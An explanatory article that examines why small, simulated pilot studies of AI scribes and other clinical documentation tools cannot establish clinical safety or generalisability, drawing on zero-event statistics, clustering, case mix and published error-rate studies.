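# Why small, simulated pilot studies of clinical AI documentation tools cannot establish clinical safety or generalisability

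## How AI documentation tools work and how they are first tested

AI documentation tools draft clinical records. The best-known kind is the AI scribe, which records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and turns it into a draft note or letter for the clinician to correct and sign. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls these products ambient voice technology. Hospitals also use related systems to draft ward-round notes, operation notes and discharge summaries, which describe what happened during a patient's stay. Some work from recorded speech and others from text staff have already typed. Nearly all current systems use a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write the draft.

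The main appeal of AI documentation tools is that they could save clinicians time. Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026) report in *Validating Digital Scribes* that documentation takes up to half of a clinician's working hours, a load that earlier research links to burnout.

Uptake has been fast, though estimates depend on who is surveyed. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals, of which 73% reported using ambient documentation and 34% reported generating discharge summaries with AI. A hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors use the tool, and figures for individual doctors are much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit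 notes. Doctors who have an AI scribe may also choose not to use it. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 100 emergency physicians used one in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters, and the patients in those encounters were slightly younger than in the others.

Estimates of how many general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes vary widely in both the UK and Australia. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. Current and past users named 34 products between them. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% used one. Neither team drew a random sample. One recruited through a market research company and got mostly doctors under 45, and the other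 recruited through an online doctors' network. In Australia, *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reports 40% from a GP news poll, while The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* gives 18.7% of 1,535 GPs and suggests that the surveys differ over what counts as use. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) urges NHS organisations to choose from a registry of 19 self-certified suppliers.

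### From the conversation to the record

Suppose a 68-year-old man sees his GP about trouble passing urine, and his wife comes with him. He says it has gone on for a year and that he gets up three times a night. He takes a tablet for blood pressure and holds up the box. The doctor orders a blood test and says the cause is not yet clear, and the visit ends after seven minutes.

A microphone captures only sound, so if nobody reads out the name on a medicine box, the tool never records the drug. A patient's wife speaking from across the room may come through faintly or over his voice. Adding a camera helps the tool identify the medicine but does not prevent every error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors in 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories, some of which may have come from confusing near-identical products, such as 145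 mg and 160 mg tablets.

Speech recognition software then filters out background noise and converts the audio into a written transcript. Even a tiny mistake can reverse the meaning. Derksen and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians had seen scribes confuse "did" with "did not". Accents, switching between languages and several people talking at once make recognition less reliable.

The transcript goes to the language model together with instructions and a template. A common template is SOAP, which stands for Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician finds), Assessment and Plan. The model has to condense the transcript, and the length of its summary may depend little on how much was said. When Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran acted consultations through seven scribes, a visit of about 11 minutes and one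 of about five produced summaries of similar length, so more detail could be lost from the longer visit. In the same test, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, each time in a scenario about the prostate, and typically benign enlargement. The Assessment heading may prompt the model to supply a diagnosis when the doctor has not reached one.

Draper and colleagues sort the resulting errors into kinds used in most of this literature. An omission is a clinically relevant fact mentioned in the consultation but missing from the note, such as the patient's getting up at night to urinate. A hallucination is a statement in the note that nothing in the consultation supports, such as "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned the chest. An incorrect fact is something that was discussed but recorded wrongly, such as symptoms lasting one week when the patient said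 one year. A tester who compares only the final note with the audio can classify an error this way but cannot tell which step caused it. "One week" could be a transcription error or an error by the language model.

The doctor then reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it. Omissions are harder to catch than errors such as a wrong duration, because nothing on the screen shows them and the doctor has to remember what the patient said. Users also differ in how often they correct drafts. Among the 141 scribe users whom Blease and colleagues surveyed, 41% corrected nearly all their drafts and 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. This difference may partly reflect better drafts and partly less careful reading, but the survey cannot separate the two.

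Finally, the note enters the patient's record. Only 55% of current users in Derksen and colleagues' survey had a scribe integrated with their computer system. The others presumably moved the text across themselves and could paste it into the wrong file. An error in the record can then be copied into a referral letter or a repeat prescription, and the next clinician will usually have no reason to doubt it.

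### What a first test looks like

Developers and researchers often begin with a pilot study, a small early study meant to test feasibility and inform a larger one. Many pilots use simulated consultations, which people act out or read from a script, with no real patient. Nobody is harmed if the tool fails, testers can run several products on the same words, and the script serves as an approximate guide to what the notes should contain.

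Draper and colleagues' study is fairly typical in scale. Actors took turns as clinician and patient in a mock surgery and performed eight scenarios. These included headache, a rash, a panic attack and memory loss, and averaged about seven minutes each. The researchers fed the recordings to the scribes on default settings and checked each summary against a human-validated transcript.

Other teams use real clinicians with acted patients. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 16 specialists spent three days testing two products at an American veterans' simulation centre. Some encounters included deliberate difficulties, such as a translator or a noisy interruption. An Ontario study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, fitted four encounters, a usability survey and an interview into 90 minutes, and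 first recruited doctors from the team's own and its partners' networks. Ward-round tools are also tested in simulation. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* used five simulated cases, including one the researchers had already used to refine the instructions to the model.

Testers then count errors, score the notes on a rating scale, or both. With the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a rater gives a note one to five points on each of nine attributes, such as accuracy, organisation and succinctness, for a maximum of 45. Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite scores of about 36.6 for a good note and 26.2 for a bad one, though raters do not always agree. With the Sheffield Assessment Instrument for Letters (SAIL), a rater works through a checklist of what a clinical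 letter should contain and adds an overall judgement. Bracken and colleagues reproduce bands in which 25 to 27 points is good and 28 to 30 is very good.

Neither total measures danger. Accuracy is one of nine attributes on the PDQI-9, so a note with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 41, well above "good". In one study that Bracken and colleagues review, notes written with ChatGPT averaged 35.9, against 30.4 for typed notes, even though four of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained invented material.

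### Three claims that a pilot can blur

People who cite a successful pilot may have any of several conclusions in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Clinical safety means an acceptably low risk that using the tool, with its users and procedures, will harm patients. Risk depends on how severe an error would be and how often it occurs. Draper and colleagues had four doctors grade each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and they note that a full risk assessment would also have to include the probability of each error. Eight scenarios chosen by researchers can produce many errors to grade, but they are a poor guide to how often those errors would occur in a surgery, where rashes, panic attacks and memory loss are not equally common.

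Generalisability is how far a result holds for patients, clinicians, sites and product versions that nobody tested. In Blease and colleagues' survey of GPs, 38% saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, 35% with complex histories and 31% when the patient's first language was not English. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that results might not hold in the kinds of consultation that a short script for two fluent speakers leaves out. Results might also not hold for later versions of a product. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating these tools, describes product changes during deployment as an ordinary feature of ambient scribes. Draper and colleagues ran their recordings between August 2024 and January 2025 and published in September 2025, by which time the software sold under the same name might well have changed.

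Deployment readiness is the narrower, more practical claim that a particular organisation can put a particular version of a tool into routine use, with the record system connected, staff trained, patient consent arranged and someone responsible for finding and fixing faults.

Safety, generalisability and readiness for use are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. A scribe might be safe in a practice where the doctors check every line and most patients speak clear English, but unsafe in another. A different scribe might perform the same way in every practice and be dangerous in all of them. A hospital can also have the microphones, training and contracts ready before anyone has measured how often the tool makes serious errors.

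The first of those cases matters most for interpreting pilots because it means that safety depends on more than the software. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, divide performance into technical, interface and system levels that depend on one another. For example, doctors can check a note more easily if the screen lets them jump from a sentence to the matching moment in the conversation, but they are less likely to check it if the clinic is running 40 minutes late. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a prospective study (one planned in advance that follows the tool on real patients from a set starting point), considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submission, so their judgement applies to the scribe and the checking together. A test that scores raw drafts leaves out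 the checking, and a test in which an unhurried volunteer reviews four notes in an afternoon includes a kind of checking that few clinics could sustain.

### How much of the literature is simulated

Simulated studies made up between a quarter and just under half of the published studies in three reviews, depending on what the reviewers included. Kerimoğlu and colleagues, who searched up to February 2025, found 16 studies of scribes that use language models. Seven used synthetic data or simulated conversations, five used real clinical data without putting the tool into live use, and four tested it in real clinics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, counted seven fictional or simulated studies out of 23. A smaller review, *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation*, had two out of eight.

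Most of the studies in these reviews involved real patients or their data, but the live studies measured a limited set of outcomes. All four live studies in Kerimoğlu and colleagues' review relied mainly on clinician surveys or interviews, which can establish that doctors feel less tired but not how many medication errors reached the record. Zhao and colleagues included only studies with data on workload or time, so their 16 real-practice studies do not fill this gap. None of the 16 studies in Kerimoğlu and colleagues' review used an established, published validation framework. Bracken and colleagues found six studies in which AI documents matched or beat the usual standard, but three of those had not checked for hallucinations.

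Samples are usually small. The studies in Zhao and colleagues' review had a median of 40 participants, ranging from four to roughly 10,000. Among the simulated studies, one had eight clinicians conduct 47 consultations, another used 40 notes from ten emergency physicians, and the largest enrolled 60 people. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) add in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that early evaluations were short and often relied on volunteers, who may already have liked the technology.

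Discharge summaries have the least evidence behind them in Zhao and colleagues' set of studies. Only two studies covered them, both using invented cases. In one, four senior doctors assessed eight reports, two of which were generated by AI. The other used six cases and 12 documents. Neither study made clear that a clinician had edited the AI's drafts before they were assessed.

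## What a few chosen cases can and cannot show: the statistics

Many pilots cover a few dozen consultations or fewer. Even if the tool makes no serious error in any of them, its true rate of serious errors could be high. A short calculation gives an upper limit for that rate.

### When nothing goes wrong

The calculation is best known from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

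Call p the true chance that the tool makes a serious error in a consultation. The chance that one note is free of serious errors is 1 − p. If the consultations are independent of one another, the chance that n notes in a row are all free of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

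At any higher error rate, a clean run would be even less likely. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 cases, though at 20 cases it already gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. For two cases it gives an impossible 150%, so very small tests need the full formula.

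| Consultations, none with a serious error | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Serious errors per 1,000 consultations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | about 780 |
| 24 | 12% | about 120 |
| 48 | 6% | about 60 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1 |

Some real tests have used very small samples. Ontario's procurement agency gave each bidding vendor two simulated recordings, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). In *Use of an ambient artificial intelligence tool to improve quality*, Balloch, Sridharan and colleagues (2024) planned 48 acted consultations at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London but used the scribe in only 24, so its errors should be judged on a sample of 24. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free consultations.

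The upper limit is a worst case, not an estimate. A smaller series has a higher limit because it contains less information, not because the procedure is more dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

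Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* proposes a less pessimistic formula and warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian calculation, which starts from existing knowledge of the risk and updates it with the new data.

How much a Bayesian analysis helps a small pilot depends on what the evaluator already believed about the error rate. If the evaluator began by treating every error rate as equally likely, 24 error-free notes give a 95% upper limit of 11.3%, close to the 11.7% from the standard formula. If the evaluator was already 95% sure that the rate was below 3% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the same 24 notes lower that limit only to 2.4%. Nearly all the reassurance in the second case comes from the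 earlier belief, which itself needs evidence. Published tests do not obviously provide it, since Draper and colleagues found errors with all seven scribes they tested, though most of the errors were minor.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

If a scribe records a drug that the doctor did not prescribe even once, that version of the scribe can make that error, however many good notes it writes afterwards. A test in which no such error occurs does not show that the scribe cannot make one. Evaluators in Ontario needed only two recordings to find inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 products that the province approved.

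One error establishes that a fault exists but is weak evidence of how common the fault is. If one note out of two contains a serious error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Testers also have to check that the error is real, because clinicians sometimes disagree about what a note should contain.

Suppose one AI scribe makes a serious error in 1 consultation in 100 and another in 1 in 1,000. In a pilot of 24 consultations, the first would have a 79% chance of making no serious errors and the second a 98% chance. A buyer who knew only that the pilot had no serious errors would therefore learn very little about which of the two had been tested.

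Small pilots are much better at catching frequent faults. A scribe that failed in one consultation in five would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 24 consultations without a failure. Running a couple of dozen scenarios before involving any patients is therefore a sensible way to reject bad products.

### Scenarios are not random draws

All these figures assume that the test consultations are independent random draws from the clinic where people will use the tool. A team could come close to this by picking at random from a month's appointments. Scenario writers instead look for cases that are instructive, easy to act and short enough to fit the day. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, experts based the simulated cases on real ones but still chose which five to use.

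The table therefore shows what a pilot could establish if it had sampled at random. When someone has chosen the scenarios, the formula gives no valid limit on the true rate in the clinic, which might be lower than the pilot suggests or much higher.

Rerunning the same scenario does not solve the problem. A language model can write a different note each time it processes the same recording, so a tester could generate 300 notes from one acted headache consultation. If all 300 were free of serious errors, the 1% limit would apply only to further notes from that recording, not to the next patient with a headache, who will describe it differently.

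### Many notes from few consultations

Studies often report many notes, sentences or ratings that all come from a few consultations. Draper and colleagues got 56 notes by running eight recordings through seven scribes. The seven notes from each recording form what statisticians call a cluster, a group of related observations. Treating all 56 as independent would be what the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, warns against this error in AI evaluation.

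The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ (the intra-cluster correlation) measures how alike they are. When ρ is 0, two notes from the same recording are no more alike than two from different recordings, and when ρ is 1, notes from the same recording are identical for the purpose of the test. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

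For Draper and colleagues' 56 notes, m is 7. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, and the 56 notes would carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. If every note had been free of serious errors, the upper limit would then be about 19%, compared with 5% for 56 independent notes. If ρ were 1, the effective sample would be eight, the number of recordings. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about medical surveys, that measuring more than one member of a cluster adds no information when all its members are identical.

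The value of 0.5 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most measured values lie between 0 and 0.20, but those come from groups such as students taught together. Seven scribes processing the same words could plausibly behave more alike than seven students. Draper and colleagues' results suggest this, with a median of five errors for the rash scenario and none for the headache. The correction matters only for statements about scribes in general, because a practice considering one of the seven products has eight notes to judge it by, whatever the value of ρ.

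Extra raters do not enlarge the sample either. Having four doctors grade each error makes the grade steadier, but it adds no new patients.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem on a larger scale. Fifty doctors helped to check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. The notes came from 18 experiments, each using 25 transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations. The team compared versions of its system document by document, so the experiments appear to have reused the same transcripts. If all 18 did, the 12,999 sentences describe the same 25 consultations.

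Counting errors per sentence also makes them look rarer than counting them per note. The doctors classed 84 hallucinations as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. That is 0.65% of sentences but nearly one for every five notes, and doctors sign whole notes. Neither rate describes a finished product, because the total includes experiments that went badly, one of which produced 25 of the 84.

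Small counts also make improvements hard to confirm. Major hallucinations fell from four to one when the instructions changed between two of the experiments, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. If the two sets of instructions were equally good and the errors occurred independently, five hallucinations would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. The fall in minor omissions from 114 to 74 is better evidence that the change helped, though it too comes from only 25 transcripts.

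Researchers who evaluate language models outside medicine have run into the same difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends error bars that allow for clustering, for instance when a reading test has several questions about one passage. With very few clusters, even these error bars can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows such methods failing on small sets of test questions, and *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for them, far more than a pilot with eight scenarios provides.

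Real consultations are clustered too, because each doctor has their own way of speaking and their own patients. If three doctors each record 100 consultations and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, so the 300 consultations give about as much information as 50 independent ones. A live study therefore needs many doctors as well as many consultations.

### The mix of visits

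An error rate is an average over different kinds of consultation, so it changes when their proportions change. These proportions are called the case mix. If w_k is the share of visits of kind k, and r_k is the error rate for that kind, the overall rate is

R = Σ w_k r_k

That is, multiply each kind's share by its error rate and add up the results.

Suppose a hypothetical AI scribe makes a serious error in 2% of simple visits and 20% of complex ones. In a pilot where 90% of visits are simple, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a clinic where 60% are simple, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The clinic's overall rate is more than twice the pilot's because more of its visits are complex, even though the scribe's error rate for each kind of visit is the same in both places.

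Several studies suggest that error rates do vary in this way. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, Dutch GPs tended to find the summaries worse for follow-up visits, telephone calls, consultations with several people and patients who switched between languages. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency department visits in which AI notes were about as good as those of human scribes for adults but worse for children. The average across all visits would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital that treats mostly children.

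A pilot can reduce this problem by publishing a separate error rate for each kind of visit, so that a clinic can put its own proportions into the formula. But each rate needs enough cases to be precise. If the invented pilot had 100 visits, ten of them were complex and two of those ten had errors. The 95% confidence interval for two errors in ten runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if the 2% rate for simple visits were exactly right, the clinic's overall rate could range from about 2% to 23%.

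When a pilot includes no visits of a particular kind, their contribution to the overall error rate is unknown. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's visits involve an interpreter, that the pilot included none of these, and that the error rate for all other visits is 2%. Those other visits contribute 1.8 percentage points to the clinic's overall error rate. The interpreted visits could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%. Testing another thousand visits without an interpreter would not narrow that range.

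Developers can answer that their scenarios were deliberately hard, so ordinary clinics should see fewer errors, and sometimes they are right. If the invented pilot had used equal numbers of simple and complex visits, its error rate would have been 11%, higher than the clinic's 9.2%. A tool that handles the translators and interruptions in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* has passed a harder test than one tried only on two people talking in a quiet room.

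But a hard scenario tests a tool only on the difficulties it contains. Coping with a noisy interruption does not show that the tool can cope with a bad telephone line or a patient with six complaints. Each difficulty also tends to appear only a few times. If a single scenario with a translator produces an error-free note, the zero-event formula gives an upper limit of 95% for the error rate, so almost any rate remains possible.

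It is also hard to predict which consultations a scribe will document poorly. In Draper and colleagues' test, notes of the memory-loss consultation scored well across all the products, while the rash scenario was among the worst for errors. They suggest that uncertainty about the diagnosis may have caused the errors, since the clinician in the easy headache scenario had stated a clear diagnosis and plan. Some of the Dutch GPs found the scribe most valuable in long or complex consultations, while others thought it more accurate in short and simple ones. Draper and colleagues expected their error rates to be slightly too low for everyday practice, because acted consultations may miss interruptions and unusual behaviour by patients.

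### From a wrong note to an injured patient

An error in a draft harms a patient only if several other things happen. The clinician has to miss it on review. Someone then has to act on it, for example by prescribing from the wrong medication list, and the action has to cause an injury. The chance of harm from a consultation is the product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(error in draft) × P(missed, if there is an error) × P(acted on, if missed) × P(injury, if acted on)

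Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, clinicians miss 20% of these, someone acts on 25% of the missed errors, and 10% of those actions injure the patient. The result is one injury in 4,000 consultations. In a busier clinic where clinicians miss 60% of the errors, it is three in 4,000. A pilot that scored the drafts would give the same result for both clinics, because it measures only how often drafts contain a serious error.

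A few chosen cases can make a tool look more or less dangerous than it is. Severity scales usually describe the harm an error could do if nobody caught it. Asgari and colleagues define a major error this way, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with real patients, uses the same approach in its ratings. A high severity score is a reason to look at an error closely, but it does not mean a patient was harmed.

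Human checking can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research on notes made with speech recognition in which checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is not clear that the same would happen with AI scribes, because speech recognition often leaves odd words that are easy to notice, whereas a language model writes fluent sentences even when they are wrong. Checking also takes time. The same review cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

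There is little evidence from real use of AI scribes. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a set of skills for trainees who use these tools, points out that reviewing drafts works only if clinicians are good at it and actually do it, and that published studies measure neither. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds little research comparing real drafts with the notes clinicians sign. Even that comparison would show only the errors clinicians corrected. To count the errors they missed, someone would have to check the signed notes against recordings of the visits.

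Few studies of AI summaries examine the later steps in the chain. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research, cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. Simulations can measure the first two probabilities if clinicians edit the drafts and testers then check the final notes. They cannot measure the last two, because an actor playing a patient does not take the prescribed medicine or return to a different doctor who relies on the note.

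## Simulated consultations with actors and scripts

In the three main simulations that classified errors by type, AI scribes omitted information far more often than they invented it. Researchers agree less about the overall quality of the notes, and two comparisons with doctors' own notes had opposite results. Much of the difference seems to come from how clearly people spoke, what else the human writers had to do while writing, and who scored the notes.

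### Counting errors against a script

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial scribes using scripts based on real consultations. A team at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, took recordings of 11 outpatient consultations in fields from cardiology to paediatrics, and a senior doctor edited the transcripts into clear scripts. Researchers read the patients' lines and trainee doctors read the doctors' lines. Two trainees read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The trainees checked the notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them, or 2.9 per note across all 44.

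The two products made similar numbers of errors, 66 and 61, but of different kinds. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. Omissions are harder to catch, so the products could carry different risks despite their similar totals. Biro's team did not grade severity, so the figure of 2.9 covers anything from failing to record which ear the doctor examined to describing irrelevant steroid injections at length.

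The scripts were also tidier than the visits they were based on. Two researchers played all the patients, and the team expects real patients and doctors to vary more in wording, tone and volume.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, graded the severity of errors. They tested four commercial scribes and one free one on recordings of 14 simulated visits, originally made to train human scribes. They played the recordings on a laptop in a quiet room, with the phone running each scribe about a foot away. On average, the notes omitted or misstated 26.3% of the key facts that two experts had listed beforehand as necessary for each visit's note.

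That average describes none of the five products well. The free one missed or misstated 46.1% of the key facts, and the commercial ones between 16.7% and 23.3%. Without the free product, the average falls to about 21%. The products also failed on different facts. Only 36% of the facts were right in all five notes and 4% were wrong in all five, so for the remaining 60% the result depended on the product. A clinic therefore cannot assume that its scribe has the faults or strengths found in another.

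Anderson and colleagues also compared transcripts from four of the products with professional ones, which helps show where errors arise. The transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth did. One product made 6.3 transcript errors per visit and another 20.9, yet their notes missed or misstated similar shares of the key facts (23.2% and 22.1%). Better speech recognition alone would probably not have prevented most of the omissions. Medication errors were an exception, since many seemed to start with a misheard drug name.

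Two clinicians then rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They found an average of three errors per note that could cause moderate to severe harm, or about two excluding the free product. Their ratings were within one point of each other 98.1% of the time, but on a scale from 0 to 4, one point can separate a low-risk error from a moderate one. The paper's average of 16.4 errors of all kinds per visit is harder to use because it falls outside its own printed 95% interval of 9 to 11.

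Thirteen errors in the 70 notes could have led to severe harm or death, and nine of those involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In the worst case, the clinician ordered immediate admission for a patient who had pneumonia with sepsis, and named the antibiotic and dose. But the free product's note recorded that the team would consider admission and start antibiotics only if they confirmed an infection.

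Omissions were the most common error in Bristol too, where Draper and colleagues found that they made up 83.8% of all errors across seven scribes. The scribes commonly left out stress at work, worries about cancer or dementia, and the effects of medicines. The doctors who graded the errors put only 5.3% of omissions in the top two severity grades, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of incorrect facts. But because omissions were so common, they still made up 60% of the errors in those two grades, and a doctor who checked a draft only for invented statements would miss most of the serious errors.

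How badly a product scores also depends on how testers weight its errors. Draper and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, an error of severity w counts for w points, so a potentially fatal error (grade 5) counts as much as two and a half negligible ones (grade 2). In the second, it counts for e^w − e points, so a potentially fatal error outweighs 31 negligible ones. The second method better reflects the idea that one grave mistake matters more than many small ones, but the exact weights are a choice. Nobody has established what score on either scale is safe enough.

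Overall quality scores do not reliably show how many errors a note contains or how serious they are. In the Bristol test, they correlated only weakly with the severity scores. In Anderson and colleagues' test, the product with the fewest errors averaged 35.0 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, while another that got a larger share of the facts wrong averaged 39.4. Raters reward notes that are organised and easy to read, but such notes can still omit important facts, such as an allergy.

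### AI notes against human notes

An error count for AI notes is more informative when compared with one for doctors' own notes, which also contain errors. Most of these comparisons use a modified PDQI-9 that replaces one of the nine attributes, whether the note is up to date, with freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, giving ten attributes and a maximum of 50 points.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration published one such comparison in April 2026. In the study, 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

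The gap between human and AI notes varied widely by case. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gives averages of 43.8 for people and 20.3 for AI in a case of back pain with background noise. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 in a case of chest pain where the doctor and patient wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a nurse's visit with a heart failure patient. The differences were not statistically significant in the other two cases, which featured accented speech. NEJM Clinician reports three human notes per case, so each human average is based on very few notes, and three of the 18 note-takers are unaccounted for.

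*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial scribes in Australia on four cases from the college examination for GPs. Two experienced GPs saw actors with the scribes running, and also typed their own notes. Three other GPs watched the videos and marked all 20 notes, unaware that a person had written some of them. The human notes had the lowest average score, 38 out of 50, compared with 40 to 45 for the scribes, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.071).

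Reddy's clinicians wrote from a recording and had no patient to look after, whereas the Australian GPs had to run the consultation as well as write it up. Recording conditions were also easier for the AI tools in the Australian study, where each scribe had its own laptop and external microphone. Each result could be right for its own conditions. Neither study included a professional human scribe, who might have outperformed both the doctors and the software.

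Scores also varied widely between raters. One of Foo and colleagues' three GPs gave the human notes an average of 27, and another gave the same notes 46. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the total score in the paper's text and 0.58 in its table. It was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination and almost zero for freedom from bias. The paper reports significant differences between the five sets of notes on accuracy and three other attributes. These differences may be less certain than they look, because the published degrees of freedom (4 and 55) match an analysis that treats all 60 ratings as independent, even though they came from only four consultations.

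The raters also marked the doctors down for hallucinations, which the study defined as anything that the recording could not verify. One GP told a patient "let's get some blood tests done" and wrote down the specific tests, including one of liver function. Another note recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only weight. A doctor who writes down which tests to order is recording a real decision, whereas the same words from an AI scribe would be a guess. Comparing notes with a transcript cannot distinguish the two, which probably made the human notes look less reliable than they were.

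The Australian result is similar to that in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from real outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

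In practice, clinicians commonly edit an AI draft rather than use it raw or type a note from scratch. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five products, told Federal Practitioner that Reddy's study did not examine this situation. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence on editing from a Dutch test, in which unedited notes scored worse than those clinicians had reviewed.

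### Changing one thing at a time

Reddy's noisy recording was also the only one about back pain, so nobody can tell how much of the 23.5-point gap came from the noise and how much from the conversation. A simulation can separate the two if testers keep the words the same and change only the noise.

In Toronto, Ha and colleagues added extra audio to four recordings of family medicine consultations and played them to six AI scribes. All six ignored typing, shuffling paper and office sounds. Interruptions by other people caused more trouble. Four products let fragments into the transcript but kept them out of the note, and one included the interruption in both. When a third person joined the conversation, two products often failed to tell the speakers apart and attributed the third person's statements to the patient. "Background noise" is too broad a category for a buyer to rely on, because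 a scribe that ignores typing may still mishandle other people's speech.

In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, the Bristol laboratory tested one scribe on speakers with different communication styles, accents and speech impairments. Trained actors played patients in four scenarios, repeating each in five communication styles based on personality traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. To test accents, the team converted corrected transcripts of five consultations into synthetic speech, changing only the voice, and added some recordings of human speakers. To test speech impairments, the team used public recordings that were not medical conversations and measured only how many words the scribe recognised.

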